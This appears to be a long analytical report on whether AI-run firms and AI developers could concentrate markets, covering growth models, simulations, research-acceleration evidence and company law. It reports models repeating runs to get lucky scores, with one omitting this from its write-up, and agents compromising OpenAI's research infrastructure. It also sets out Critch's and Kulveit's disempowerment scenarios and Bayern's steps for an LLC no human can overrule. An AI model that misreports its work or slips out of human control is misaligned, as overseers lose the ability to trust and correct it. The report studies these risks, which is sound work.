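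The shares depend only on how much the faster firm gains on its rival each year. In this example, the ratio of their growth factors is 2.5 / 2 = 1.25, so the faster firm gains 25% a year. If the two firms grew by 10% and 15% instead, the faster firm's growth rate would still be 1.5 times its rival's, but it would gain only about 4.5% a year. After ten years it would have 61% of the market, and the HHI would be about 5,240. AI can therefore concentrate a market much sooner by raising every firm's growth rate in the same proportion.

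Few firms keep growing at the same rate as they get bigger. To allow for this, suppose that each firm's sales, measured in millions of dollars, follow this rule:

next year's sales = a × (this year's sales)ᵇ

The value of a is 2 for the slower firm and 2.5 for the faster one. Setting b to 1 gives the first example. When b is below 1, growth slows as a firm gets larger, which economists call diminishing returns to size. When b is above 1, size makes further growth easier.

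| Returns to size | b | Faster firm's share after ten years | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing | 0.8 | 73% | 6,060 |
| Constant | 1 | 90% | 8,250 |
| Increasing | 1.1 | 97% | 9,460 |

With diminishing returns, the faster firm's share never rises above about 75%, because both firms eventually stop growing. With increasing returns, its share keeps rising towards 100%.

Returns to size also determine whether a head start lasts. Suppose the firms are equally good, so a is 2 for both, but one starts 10% larger, with 52.4% of the market. With constant returns, it still has 52.4% after ten years. With diminishing returns, its lead almost disappears, and with increasing returns, its share grows to 56%. If returns are increasing, a firm could therefore take over a market because it started first, even if it was never better managed.

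Patel in effect argues that AI-run firms will have increasing returns, because a larger firm has more copies to learn from and more profit to spend on planning. An AI developer might also use its models to build better models. But no firm can grow this fast in one market for long. In the example with constant returns, the two firms' combined sales rise more than 5,000-fold, so they would have to enter new markets or run out of customers.

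### Twenty AI retailers in one market

*Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a few AI-run firms would pull ahead when all of them started with the same amount of money. It simulated 20 retailers, each run by a different language model. In each of six rounds, the retailers bid for a limited stock of eight products and paid what they had bid. They then set their own prices and wrote a slogan. Buyers were more likely to notice a retailer whose slogan suited their tastes, and they bought from the cheapest one they had noticed.

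Zheng and colleagues repeated the simulation ten times. They measured inequality in the retailers' wealth with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every firm has the same amount and close to 1 when one firm has nearly everything. The coefficient rose from 0.07 to 0.21. The four largest firms' share rose from 23% to 33%. If all 20 firms had been equal, that share would have been 20%. By the end, about 40% of the retailers were still active.

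The HHI, a measure of market concentration, stayed between about 800 and 1,000, which Zheng and colleagues describe as competitive. A leading group of firms had emerged, but no firm was close to a monopoly.

Profits were much more unequal. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned an average of 36,589 in the simulation's currency, more than one and a half times its starting money, while eight of the 20 models earned less than 1,400. The four most profitable models earned about 73% of all profit. A regulator who looked only at the HHI would see healthy competition and miss this gap in profits.

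Success in the auctions explains much of the difference. Retailers that won stock could sell it and bid with more money in the next round, while those that won nothing had no revenue. This resembles increasing returns to size. Yet firms kept changing places in the ranking, and profit margins fell over the rounds, so the leaders still faced competition.

Some of the gap came from incompetence. Qwen3 30B-A3B did not make a successful bid in any of the ten runs, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to invalid bids. The simulation also used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If 20 retailers each used one of today's strongest models, probably none would drop out because of invalid bids, and their results might be more alike.

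Six rounds are too few to show where the market would settle. Most of the retailers' adjustment came between the first and second rounds, so in a longer run the early rise in inequality could have levelled off, or the leaders could have used their growing cash to buy nearly all the stock. New retailers could not enter the simulated market, which protected the leaders, but buyers did not remember where they had shopped, so the leaders could not build up loyal customers.

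Market-Bench therefore modestly supports the idea that differences in skill produce a group of winners. It does not test Patel's main argument, because the retailers could not copy themselves, pool their experience or expand beyond the stock on offer.

### Rivals with the same model

A firm gains less from a better AI chief executive if rivals can soon get one as good. Goldfarb expects powerful AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and competition between AI developers would help. If the slower firm in the growth example rents an equally good AI chief executive after three years and then matches its rival's growth, the faster firm's share stays at about 66% instead of reaching 90%, and the HHI stops at about 5,520. Similarly, in CoffeeBench, GPT-6 Astra earned less when a strong model ran the other firms.

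In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs suggest that if all firms could use the same AI, the differences between them could depend most on their internal data and how they reorganise their work. New firms may have an advantage in reorganising because they have no old procedures to replace. Large firms may find it easier to get computing power and good terms from AI developers. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper appeared, but the paper does not represent the company's position.

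Much of the disagreement about concentration is about how valuable private data will be. In Patel's example, General Motors could hire engineers as good as Tesla's, or copy AI engineers with the same skills, but it would still lack Tesla's self-driving model and the millions of hours of driving data used to train it. Hadfield and Koh describe a feedback loop in which agents produce training data as they work, the data improves the agents, and better agents win more work.

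This loop might not run forever, for two reasons. Hadfield and Koh acknowledge that extra data brings diminishing returns when used for prediction, although they expect AI agents to keep improving for longer. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI may become good at uncovering competitors' secrets. A firm cannot rely on its methods to stay ahead if a rival can work them out from its products and prices.

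### Mistakes that every copy makes

Copying an AI manager copies its errors along with its skill. Suppose that a chain has 1,000 shops and that each manager has a 1% chance of setting a disastrous price on any given day. If the managers make their mistakes independently, about ten shops go wrong on a typical day, and the chain can absorb the loss. If every manager is the same model with the same information, the average number of mistakes is the same, but all 1,000 shops go wrong together on about one day in 100, and the chain could lose everything at once.

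Mona's order for 120 eggs cost the Stockholm café very little. A thousand cafés under the same agent might have ordered 120,000 eggs. Deliberate attacks would spread the same way, because a forged document that fools one copy will probably fool the others. Hadfield and Koh mention the 2010 "flash crash," which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and which automated trading probably made worse.

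A large firm can reduce the danger of shared errors by testing each change in a few shops first, or by having a different model check important decisions. Both precautions reduce the speed and uniformity that made copying attractive. Shared errors also do less to slow the largest firm if its rivals rent the same model, because those rivals may make the same mistake on the same day.

### Planning without a market test

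Patel himself doubts that one firm would absorb the whole economy. He follows Branwen's argument that planning inside a firm needs an outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market. A company that buys its packaging can compare suppliers' prices, but if it makes all its own and nobody else sells any, it can't easily tell whether it is wasting money.

An AI chief executive could look for substitutes, such as continuing to buy a tenth of its packaging from outside or letting several divisions compete for computing power and money. But outside purchases only help while there are independent suppliers, and divisions run by copies of the same model might all overlook the same better method.

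A giant firm might become inefficient for these reasons and still keep its market. A monopoly can waste a lot and still make a profit, because its customers have nowhere else to go. It loses its position only if a competitor can enter and offer something better, so the market test protects customers mainly while entry is still easy.

### Premises, customers and regulators

Some inputs stay scarce no matter how many AI workers a firm can copy. An AI-run chain might plan a thousand cafés in an afternoon, but it would still need leases, ovens and baristas. If management and office work make up 20% of a café's costs, getting them for free would lower total costs by only 20%. Chatterji and colleagues expect that the activities AI affects least may come to limit production. This should slow shops and factories more than software companies, which need little besides computing power.

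Differences in customers' tastes can also limit a firm's growth, which is why a large cost advantage won so few customers in the bookkeeping example. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that people may still want human therapists, coaches and judges, even if AI could do the work.

Regulation can hold back a leading AI-run firm or help it against smaller rivals. Privacy rules can stop a company from combining all its customers' data, and licensing rules can require a human doctor or pilot. But Klein and Wieczorek point out that heavy compliance costs set a minimum size for firms in industries such as finance and health care. A legal department that costs $2 million a year is a minor expense for a large bank but could bankrupt a small one.

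Competition authorities can also block a merger that would give one company too much of a market. An AI-run firm that grew the way Patel describes would have little need for mergers, because it could open copies of its own business instead of buying rivals. Merger review would not apply to that kind of growth.

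## What changes when the competing firms are AI developers

An AI developer can use its own model to help build a better one, because a good model speeds up its research. The model might one day manage the company as well. A chain of AI-run shops can copy its managers, but it does not get a better model by opening more shops. AI developers also supply the models that would run other firms, so they could affect competition even in markets where they sell nothing else.

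### When a lead grows

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes an "intelligence feedback loop". A developer with better internal models than its rivals can finish its next model sooner, and that model then speeds up work on the one after. The leader's advantage could keep growing, as long as progress does not become harder too quickly.

Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to develop. It makes research 50% faster, but the easiest improvements are gone, so the following generation takes 20% more work. That generation needs 12 × 1.2 / 1.5 = 9.6 months, and if the pattern continues, each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. If research instead gets 20% faster while the work grows by 50%, the second generation takes 15 months, and each later one takes 25% longer than the one before.

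Suppose a second developer follows the same path six months behind. The table shows how many generations ahead the leader is when it finishes its first, fourth, seventh and tenth generations.

| Time needed for each new generation | First | Fourth | Seventh | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 2.94 |
| Stays the same | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rises by 25% | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

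The follower is always six months behind, but that lag grows to almost three generations as progress speeds up, while customers might hardly notice the difference between the two models if progress slows down. The pattern in the first row cannot continue forever, because the shrinking times between generations add up to only five years, and infinitely many generations would have to fit within them.

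A shortage of computing power could slow the loop much sooner. However quickly their agents write code, developers need chips to test ideas and train models. If six of the 12 months are spent waiting for experiments, agents that do everything else ten times faster shorten the total only to 6.6 months. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) calls computing power a limit on progress that may matter more as other obstacles disappear.

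Agents may also run out of easy improvements. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI system that improved on the best human versions of a piece of code by more than 15%. The code was part of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. The engineers who had set the task said the system's strategy resembled the best human ones but was better executed. By contrast, Muon, a training method that cut the time needed to train a small language model by 21%, came from original human research. If agents mostly refine existing human ideas, their contribution could shrink once they have refined the good ones.

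Copying helps the follower catch up because it can skip the experiments that failed for the leader. It might need ten months for a generation that took the leader 12, which would narrow a six-month gap by two months per generation. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the research group Forethought, gives the example of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a graph of how performance improved with more computing, which made similar systems much easier to build. A developer that sells access to its model also lets rivals train their own models on its answers.

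Developers can slow this down by publishing less. When the research organisation METR studied Anthropic's progress, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A commenter on the LessWrong version of Forethought's essay, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects far fewer leaks once AI does the research, because no employee will know the secrets and no human spy can join the team. Fewer leaks would not protect a model that is on public sale, though.

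### How much of the research AI does now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the increase may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

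The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

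In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a useful method themselves. It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on AI chips, without internet access, and asked for a new way to improve a model after its initial training. It compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

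Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Sol did not mention this in its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human paper in training, still did not fully solve the task.

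This is one test of one kind of discovery, and agents can speed up research without discovering anything. For example, a researcher whose agents fix broken code overnight can try more of their own ideas. METR's evidence from Anthropic is consistent with this. In October, Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, the models would have been improving at about 1.2 times their earlier rate without AI assistance.

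The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR also had no equivalent company working without AI to compare with Anthropic. Still, METR had access to internal data, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the unpublished evidence is stronger than the published evidence. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away.

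Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from records of everyday work. An extrapolation from benchmarks suggested that by September the best models could complete tasks of about 27 hours with 80% reliability. In OpenAI's internal data the figure was roughly 12 minutes, and in Google's it was about nine. Real requests are vaguer than benchmark tasks, and some may be impossible, so the internal figures could understate what the models can do, but they are still a better guide to how long a developer can leave an agent unsupervised.

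Developers may also be at different points in the loop. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad request under human supervision, and it supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. FutureSearch notes that Google, by contrast, listed its own thresholds as not reached in its documentation for Gemini 4 Argon.

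### From research to executive control

A model can do much of a developer's research without running the company. OpenAI's September report says that people still set its research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems". High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded.

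The research skills that AI models lack are close to those of an executive. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models did well at coding and data analysis but poorly at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. An AI chief executive at a developer would face harder versions of the same problem. It would have to decide which unproven idea deserves a billion dollars of computing, and how many chips to move from paying customers to research. It would also need to raise money and negotiate with governments, and nobody has tested AI systems on those tasks with stakes close to these.

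None of the largest developers is an AI-run firm in the sense used here, because people approve their most important decisions. The acceleration at Anthropic happened under human management, so the feedback loop can begin without an AI chief executive.

It could, however, create pressure to appoint one. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. Two weeks is about 4% of a generation that takes a year. If a generation took seven weeks, as the tenth one does in the first row of the table, the same pause would take up more than a quarter of it. Ordinary delays, such as waiting for a board meeting, would also take up a larger share of each generation. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* similarly argues that, in research, the advantage of automating first gives companies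 a strong incentive to take people out of the process.

### What a supplier can do to AI-run firms

A firm that rents its AI chief executive from a developer depends on that developer more than most companies depend on any supplier. The developer could raise the price or change the model, and if it stopped providing the model, the firm would need a new chief executive at once.

How much the developer can charge depends on the next-best model. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 a year with the best model and $170,000 with another that costs $20,000. The firm would pay up to $50,000 for the best one, because at that price either model leaves it with $150,000. If a second developer released an equally good model, the two would have to compete on price. Korinek and Vipra reported that in late 2024 the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models, and Meta was giving its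 Llama models away.

A free model also protects firms against losing access. If the firm in the example could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download and operate, no developer could shut the firm down completely. The firm would lose some profit until it found a better replacement. Moving its memory and instructions to a different model would also take work, and the CEO-Bench results showed that a model's performance as a manager can change with the software around it.

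Developers also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Mowshowitz reports that including Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. A developer that entered the insurance business could run its insurer on a model that no rival could rent. But developers can also hold models back for other reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its own researchers' use of Astra because of preliminary evidence that the model had critical abilities in cyberattacks.

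A developer's own businesses could have lower costs than rivals using the same model. OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day at public prices, but this figure does not show what the company actually pays, as The Rundown AI points out about similar figures from August. If a day of an AI executive's work costs $60 in computing and sells for $100, every independent firm pays $40 more than the developer's own subsidiary. But the developer gives up that $40 for each day it uses the model itself, so it gains by entering a market only if it can earn more there than by renting the model to the firms already in it.

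The supplier may also be able to see its customers' plans. An AI chief executive needs to read the firm's costs to set prices, and those records pass through the developer's computers unless the firm runs the model itself. A contract can forbid the developer from using the records, but customers would find it hard to detect violations. Korinek and Vipra suggest that regulators could require developers to store certain data separately, so that their other products and sister companies cannot access it. They also consider requiring large companies to share data with competitors, which would help smaller developers but conflict with privacy law.

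If one developer's model runs two rival firms, the developer may have an interest in how hard they compete. The two bookkeeping apps from the beginning of this report had 16,000 customers between them when both charged $6, and 12,000 when both charged $8. Setting aside any effect of the fee on their prices, the developer's monthly income would be:

| How the developer charges | Both apps at $6 | Both apps at $8 |
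|---|---|---|
| 50 cents per customer | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 10% of sales | $9,600 | $9,600 |
| 10% of profit | $6,400 | $7,200 |

A developer that takes a share of profits gains when the apps using its model keep prices high, while one that charges for use gains when they compete. Most developers now charge by use or by subscription. If they start selling complete AI chief executives for a share of profits, as a human executive might be paid, they would have a reason to make those executives compete less aggressively. This would add to the tendency of identical models to choose similar prices.

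### How many developers the market can support

All of these powers grow if there are fewer developers to choose from. In 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of other models, Vipra and Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model is very expensive but serving one more customer costs little, and the same model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice.

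Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra revised their account to describe fierce competition, but still warned that it might not last. They compare AI with digital platforms, where many companies lost money for years until one or a few survived and began to earn monopoly profits. AI models have weaker network effects, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another joins. But users are often slow to switch, and the rising cost of the best models pushes developers out of the market.

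Suppose all developers together earn $100 billion a year after the cost of running their models, and each has to spend $10 billion a year to keep up with the best. The market can support ten developers. If the required spending triples every year while earnings double, the market can support six after one year, four after two, and two after three. If earnings grow faster than spending, it can support more developers each year. Spending on computing for the leading models had been roughly tripling each year, but Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster. In the abstract of the version published in 2025, they still predict only that economies of scale "may" increase concentration.

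No AI developer had a large lead in October 2026. On Epoch AI's general index of model ability, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Google had nearly caught up after trailing for most of the year. If Anthropic had been progressing at 1.9 times the old pace while its rivals stayed at the old pace, it would have gained almost 11 months of ordinary progress on them every year. The close scores suggest that its rivals have sped up too, or that copying has offset much of Anthropic's gain.

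Open-weight models were not far behind. The best of them, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. Mantell and Stewart estimate that it lags by six to seven months. This small gap limits what suppliers can charge, because a firm that refuses their terms can still use a model about as good as the best ones from last spring.

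This evidence has two weaknesses. The index covers only models on sale, so a developer could have a much larger lead in private. And as the first table shows, a constant six-month lag matters more if progress accelerates. In a market where the best AI chief executive wins most of the customers, that lag could then ruin firms that use the free one.

### Could one developer outgrow the economy?

Forethought considers a more extreme possibility, in which one country or company ends up producing more than the rest of the world combined. The argument starts from the idea that AI systems and robots can produce more AI systems and robots, so a larger economy might also grow faster. Forethought uses this formula:

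Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose k is 0.001, the leader starts with an output of 60, and everyone else starts with a combined output of 40. At first the leader grows by 6% a year and the others by 4%.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
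|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

The formula gives the leader infinite output soon after year 16, so it must stop being accurate before then. If the leader began with 40 instead and the others traded freely with one another, their joint economy of 60 would outgrow the leader's. Forethought therefore concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world, and no AI developer is close to that size.

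To get there, a company would first need a monopoly on the most capable AI. Forethought suggests that the company could automate its research before anyone else and use that lead to buy up most of the world's AI chips, lobby for favourable rules or even sabotage its rivals. It would then have nearly all of the world's best cognitive labour, but would still need factories, machines and power stations to use it.

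The world has about $400 trillion of such physical capital. In Forethought's example, the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival catches up. It would have to double its capital every month to match the world's total in that time, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Forethought estimates that capital would double once a year in the period just after AI matches human ability. At that rate the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would take between eight and nine years to reach $400 trillion. Forethought later added that AI might improve a great deal before the building began, which would make faster doubling more plausible, but it still calls the scenario unlikely.

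Copying is the main objection in Forethought's own analysis. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside any one company or country. To profit from its AI, a developer would, for example, sell a German manufacturer advice on building better robots, and those robots would be in Germany. If several developers offered the same advice, the manufacturer could keep most of the gain, but a single developer could charge a monopoly price and keep most of it. That developer might dominate the economy this way without owning a factory, since even a tenth of world output would be worth more than $10 trillion a year.

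An AI-run developer might resist copying better than a country could. Forethought expects a company to be better coordinated than a country, and so more willing to refuse deals that help others catch up. A company with no human employees might be stricter still. But each refusal loses it revenue it needs to buy factories. Governments could also step in, and would have good reason to, since so much industrial capacity could be turned to military use.

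The LessWrong commenter thinks Forethought is too cautious, and that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. Grilo (2026), introducing *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, makes the opposite criticism of related work by the researcher Damon Binder, who argues that advanced AI will set off an explosion of industrial growth. Grilo thinks Binder's analyses show that such an explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

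The same objection applies to the nine-month monopoly. In October, open-weight models trailed the leading models by six to seven months on cybersecurity, and several large developers were closer, so on current evidence a leader would lose its monopoly in less than nine months. The leader would need to keep a much stronger model secret and use it to build factories faster than anyone ever has.

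## Who would own and control AI-run firms

Company law in Delaware, where many of the largest US companies are incorporated, and in Britain requires a company to have people at the top but lets them hand nearly all the work of running it to an AI system. Even an AI developer that outgrew every rival would need a human board if it were a Delaware corporation. Some researchers argue that competition would push boards to hand the work of running their companies to AI systems until people had only formal control.

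### Who has to be human

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors. The directors oversee the business and appoint officers, such as the chief executive. Pension funds and other companies can be shareholders, as well as people. An AI system cannot own shares in its own name because it is not a legal person, which is an entity that can hold property, sign contracts and go to court.

Delaware's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a human being (a "natural person"). The section on officers has no such rule, and lets the bylaws or the board decide which officers a company has and what they do. A court might still find that an AI system cannot hold an office because it is not a legal person. The board could avoid this problem by giving a person the title of chief executive and having them carry out the AI system's decisions.

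The rule about directors may also have a gap. A company's certificate of incorporation can transfer the board's powers to another "person or persons", and the statute does not say that these must be "natural" persons. A founder might therefore try to give those powers to a second company controlled by an AI system. Judges might well reject this, but the wording does not clearly rule it out.

Britain's *Companies Act 2006* requires a company to have at least one human director. Other companies can fill the remaining seats, according to the Act's official notes. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015 that would require every director to be human, but by August 2026 ministers had brought it into force only for limited purposes. The government can order a company with no human director to appoint one, with a deadline of one to three months. Since November 2025, directors have had to verify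 their identity, which makes it harder to register an invented person.

### Who answers for an AI chief executive

An AI system has no money to pay damages and cannot go to prison, so a customer with a complaint has to sue the company. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

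Directors can also be personally liable. According to Delaware's account of its company law, directors owe duties of loyalty and care both when they manage a company and when they oversee its managers. Courts defer to the business decisions of directors who meet these duties, so a board that tested an AI chief executive, limited its powers and read its reports would probably not be liable even if the AI system lost money. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware directors have risked liability if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company. A board that appointed an AI chief executive and then stopped paying attention might therefore be liable.

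It is less clear how far directors may rely on what an AI chief executive tells them. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, on reports from officers and employees, or on another "person" whom the company chose carefully for their expertise. An AI system's report might count as a company record. If it doesn't, the directors may not be protected, because the statute may not recognise an AI system as an officer, employee or other person. A cautious board would have a human finance officer check the important figures.

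In British law, a shadow director is a person outside the board whose instructions the directors usually follow, and who can owe the same duties as they do. An AI system that instructed a board would fit this description, except that it is not a person. If the AI's developer or a major shareholder decided what the system recommended, a court might ask whether the developer or shareholder was the shadow director.

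### A company with no members

The rules about human directors apply to corporations. Many US businesses are instead limited liability companies (LLCs), which have members instead of shareholders and can largely write their own rules. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, argues that existing law already allows an LLC with no people in it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, describes four steps:

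1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the LLC's internal rules, under which the LLC does whatever a particular AI system decides.
3. The founder transfers the system and its equipment to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The LLC could then own property, sign contracts and sue, and nobody inside it could overrule the AI system.

The legal scholar Matthew Scherer objects that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member left. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition cannot override the rest of the statute, which lets a New York LLC survive without members in some situations. Virginia's law also mentions LLCs that have no members when they begin. But New York and the model law that many states follow set a default time limit for finding a new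 member, so Bayern's argument is stronger for an LLC that has no members temporarily than for one that never replaces them.

Bayern also describes ways to get almost the same result without a company that has no members. A founder could create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and leave both. Or the founder could recruit 1,000 strangers as members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 of them to vote no. At most 980 could then vote yes, so the members could never overrule the AI system.

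If one US state allowed algorithms to control companies, that would be enough, because other states generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs. Davis quotes another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, who concludes that competition between states to attract companies makes it "virtually impossible" for any government to regulate algorithmic control of them. LoPucki also points out that a company controlled by an algorithm could spend money on political campaigns.

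Few founders would have a good reason to create a memberless company, though, because a founder who leaves gives up all future profits. Bayern considers an LLC with one remaining human member fragile, because that member could rewrite the agreement and take the gains, but most investors would want that power. Memberless companies would appeal mainly to enthusiasts, or to criminals who wanted to distance themselves from a business. Such a company would also need a bank account and somebody to defend it in court, and Bayern accepts that ordinary regulation would still apply to it.

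### How competition could push people out

A company's human directors could all keep their positions and still lose control of it. In a scenario from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, this begins when companies buy software that recommends better business decisions, and managers find that it can do most of their jobs. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

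At first people benefit from cheap goods, which makes it hard to show a court that the companies are doing harm. Directors become unsure whether their companies still serve people. By the time the directors are certain they do not, everyone depends on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that companies and governments treat people fairly well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems can replace people in these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to respond to what people want. People could give up their influence through a series of individually sensible decisions, without any AI system rebelling or seizing power.

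*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the automated corporation, explores a milder outcome as one possibility, not a forecast. The first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Later in the decade, many companies that are slow to automate fail because they cannot match their rivals' prices. Most countries still require human directors in 2041, but those directors increasingly rely on AI systems to do much or all of their work. The automated companies cause less of the kind of harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-run ones they replaced, though some systematically break the law.

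All three accounts assume that a company loses business when it waits for a person to approve its decisions. Critch's ending also requires that owners lose the power to replace the AI system and that profits stop reaching people. Any one of these assumptions could be false even if the others are true.

### Whether waiting for approval loses customers

Requiring human approval raises a firm's costs, but the firm can still survive. Suppose that approval raises one bookkeeping firm's marginal cost by 10%, from $2 to $2.20 per customer. Under the demand formula from the start of this report, that firm still keeps about 49% of the customers. If each firm has fixed costs of $30,000 a month, the firm with human approval makes a profit of about $500 a month and its rival about $2,400, so the first firm could make a loss in a bad month. If the two firms' apps were identical, it would lose all its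 customers to the rival.

Approval also takes time, which matters much more in some industries than in others. Waiting a day for a director's approval adds less than 0.1% to a four-year drug trial but 20% to a five-day delivery. An online price change that normally takes a minute would take more than 1,400 times as long. Financial traders and advertising platforms already let software make quick decisions like this, while people decide how much money it may use.

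A company can also require human approval for only the most important decisions. If an AI chief executive makes 1,000 decisions a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all would require more than ten full-time workers, while one person could check the 20 largest in less than two hours. Directors can approve some decisions in advance. Delaware lets them sign a consent that takes effect if a specified event happens within 60 days, so a board could agree in June to buy a supplier if its price fell below $10 million in July.

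A rule that humans must approve the largest decisions works badly when many small decisions add up to a large one. For example, a series of minor price changes can amount to a price war or a cartel. A director might also approve the 20 largest decisions after reading only the AI system's summaries, which would satisfy the rule with little human judgment.

No experiment has yet tested whether speed gives AI-run firms an advantage over firms that wait for human approval. CEO Arena is designed to wait for all eight firms before moving on, so a faster firm gains no advantage from its speed. In real businesses, most owners who delegated general management to an AI system have lost money or have yet to report a profit, so boards that keep control are not yet at a competitive disadvantage. That could change quickly if the systems improve.

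In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving fast but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. For example, even if an AI system discovered a drug in a week, the company would still need years of clinical trials. This is a good reason to doubt that most industries will suddenly have to choose between automation and bankruptcy.

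Physical and legal delays are a weaker reason to expect human control to last. Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of these obstacles, and ask how institutions could make drug testing faster. As the delays shrink, human approval takes up a larger share of the remaining time.

### Dismissing an AI system that nobody can evaluate

Shareholders have strong formal powers. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director without giving a reason. In Britain, shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority vote, whatever the director's contract says. New directors could then replace the AI chief executive, which has no employment contract and no right to compensation.

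A board that has the right to dismiss a chief executive is not always able to do so. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman returned and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. An AI chief executive would have no friends among the investors, but a company might depend on it more than OpenAI depended on Altman. If it managed every supplier and wrote all the company's software, the board might be unable to run the business for even a day without it.

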